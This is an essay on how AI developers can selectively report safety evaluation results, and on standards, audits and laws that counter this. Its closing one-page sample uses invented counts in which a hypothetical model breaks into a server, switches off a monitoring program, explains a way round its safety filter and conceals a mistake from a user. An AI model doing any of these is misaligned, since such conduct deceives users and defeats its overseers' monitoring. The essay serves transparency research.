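The database can also store the model's individual answers, which are sometimes more informative than the score. Batzner and colleagues reran parts of HELM and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning test, the Pythia models had scored zero in HELM's official record because their answers were blank. In the new runs they did answer and scored slightly above zero. The blanks came from a fault in how HELM's organisers had run the models, but a reader who had only the scores would have seen just that the models did very badly.

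The database makes it harder to withdraw a result after submission, but submission is voluntary, so a developer can submit its good results and withhold the bad ones. The 200,000 results cover about 0.4% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results.

Wohnig and colleagues propose something closer to a school exam. Testers would keep the questions secret until the model took the test, run every model in the same sealed environment, and log all inputs and outputs. They would also publish a hash of each log, a short code computed from the file, so that an outsider who later saw the log could check that nobody had edited it. This would protect the results of each test, but it wouldn't stop a company from practising on similar questions in private and entering only its best-performing version, unless the rules limited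 entries.

### A standard for dangerous-capability reports

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria and a three-page template. A report should state how many questions the test had, how the developer chose them if it used only some, which safeguards were on, how many times the developer ran the test, and how human experts did on it. It should also state what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer decided this beforehand.

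Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria in their tally, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly, and none met any of the other seven. No report gave a sample question or stated what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. All three researchers had helped write the standard, which was published after the reports. They had picked companies with unusually detailed reports, so most other developers would presumably have done worse.

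Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favored the model. Google DeepMind had reported its scores truthfully, but without the human scores, readers couldn't tell that the model was performing at about the level of an expert.

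STREAM grades how well a report describes each test it includes, but not whether it includes every test. A developer could run twelve tests, describe one superbly and earn full marks for it. A criterion requiring a list of every test the developer ran would close this important gap with very little extra work.

### Outside auditors

An outside tester can run the tests that a developer would rather skip. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it ran its own evaluations and considered the results reported by the developer, Z.ai. This shows how the model does on tests that Z.ai didn't choose, but doesn't reveal any results that Z.ai left unpublished. To find those, an auditor needs the developer's logs. In a test by Luo and colleagues, access to logs also helped an AI auditor detect selection in automated research.

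Auditors don't always tell the public what they find, either. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. It put one in its "controllable" risk category, three in "low" and nine in "medium". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says most of the institute's reported results are anonymous. Nine of the 15 models were Alibaba's, so at least three of them must have been in the medium group, but a customer couldn't tell which ones. Anonymity may well persuade companies to take part, but it also means no particular company has to answer for a bad result.

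### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with no exception for unfavourable results. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that summarised only its reassuring results might break the law, depending on how a court read "misleading". Developers may redact trade secrets and details that threaten security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public doesn't see them.

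The statute concerns only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. So the hypothetical developer would probably have to summarise the tests in which its model broke into a server and switched off a monitor, but not the one in which it miscounted a column of figures.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. It asks companies to report more than California does, but mostly to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories must give the office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's large-scale risks, which includes bad ones, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

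Random samples guard well against selection because the company can't pick its favourite transcripts, but five would usually miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random runs would include a bad one only about 5% of the time, so the office would need to ask for more. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Neither California nor the EU code sets a fixed list of tests, so a developer can still choose a test that its model is likely to pass.

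### The costs of publishing everything

McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. In their sample entry for a biological weapons test, they black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but give the approximate number of missing words and how hard the question was compared with the rest of the test. A reader can judge what the test demanded without learning anything useful to an attacker.

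Length is a harder problem because readers may look at only part of a long report. If a report lists 200 results, four of them alarming, a busy reader who looks at ten at random will miss all four about 81% of the time. Enke's participants also neglected the hidden numbers more when they could see more numbers, so a longer report could make readers less careful about what it still omits. *Evaluation Cards* deals with this by offering two views of the same record. Researchers can see each missing setting by name, while policy staff get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

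A developer can also make alarming results seem rare by adding easy tests to the report. If four of twelve results are alarming, the share is a third. Adding 88 easy tests that the model passes lowers the share to 4%, and every statement in the report remains true. The overall pass rate is therefore useful only if somebody other than the developer chose the tests.

The most serious drawback of requiring developers to publish every result is that they may decide not to run some tests. Suppose a hard test costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of an alarming result. Publishing a good result brings in $1 million of sales, while publishing an alarming one loses $10 million. A developer that can hide bad news expects to gain $500,000 by running the test, but one that must publish expects to lose $2.5 million. It therefore skips the test, and nobody learns about any fault the test would have found.

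That calculation leaves out the value of finding a fault early. If finding it before customers do would save the developer $12 million, running the test is once again worthwhile, with an expected gain of $1.1 million. Lawmakers could strengthen this incentive to test by making companies liable for harm from faults that a standard test would have caught. They could also let developers delay publication briefly while they make repairs, or require a minimum list of tests.

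Such a list would make a skipped test visible. Even an informal list, such as the tests a developer has run in the past, has some effect. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute considered it a step backwards that Anthropic's latest risk assessment did not include a trial of how much its model helps people. Outsiders could notice the omission because Anthropic had run such trials before. They would have no earlier trials to compare against if a developer had never run one, which is an argument for having someone other than the developer write the list.

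### A one-page summary

Most readers will never open the full report, so the invented developer should also publish a single page that covers all twelve tests. It could look like this, with invented counts:

> **We ran 12 tests on the release version between 1 and 20 March. Four gave cause for concern. All 12 are listed here, with the most serious first.**

| Test | What happened | What we publish |
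|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack a practice server | Broke in: 8 of 50 runs | Count only. The method works on software still in use; details due after repair. |
| 2. Leave a monitoring program on | Switched it off: 2 of 100 | All transcripts |
| 3. Keep the safety filter's weaknesses private | Explained a way round it: 11 of 200 | Count only. The method still works. |
| 4. Admit a mistake to the user | Concealed it: 6 of 200 | All transcripts |
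| 5. Refuse help with a pathogen | Refused: 300 of 300 | Count only. The prompts are hazardous. |
| 6. Refuse help with fraud | Refused: 300 of 300 | All transcripts |
| 7. Ignore instructions hidden in a web page | Ignored them: 200 of 200 | All transcripts |
| 8. Stay within permitted files | Complied: 200 of 200 | All transcripts |
| 9. Ask before deleting data | Asked: 200 of 200 | All transcripts |
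| 10. Count a column of figures | Wrong: 14 of 100 | All transcripts |
| 11. Fill in a long spreadsheet | Lost its place: 9 of 100 | All transcripts |
| 12. Put dates in order | Wrong: 5 of 100 | All transcripts |

> We did not run a trial of whether the model helps novices with laboratory work, because of its cost, so we don't know what it would have found. We also ran 31 tests on earlier versions and 4 pilots, which are in the full report. An auditor compared this list with our computing logs, found no other tests of the release version, and read everything we withheld.

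Every test gets one row, whatever its result, and the three tests with secret details still have counts. The developer can't make the page look better by withholding a test, because the row would remain. The line about the missing trial matters as much as any result, because a reader might otherwise assume the twelve tests were a complete examination. Even a perfect result of 300 refusals out of 300 is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

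Someone will copy the first row and leave out the rest. The developer can prepare for this by labeling each transcript, for example "Test 2 of 12; this happened in 2 of 100 runs", so that copies of the transcript include the denominator. In Enke's experiment, a one-line reminder of the missing numbers greatly reduced people's neglect of them. Nobody has tried this with AI transcripts, and a determined campaigner can crop out the label.

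A developer may run hundreds of tests, too many to fit on a page. It could then list every test that crossed a threshold set in advance, give the number that didn't, and link to the full table. The threshold still filters the results, but readers can see it, and the developer can't change it after learning which results it would hide.
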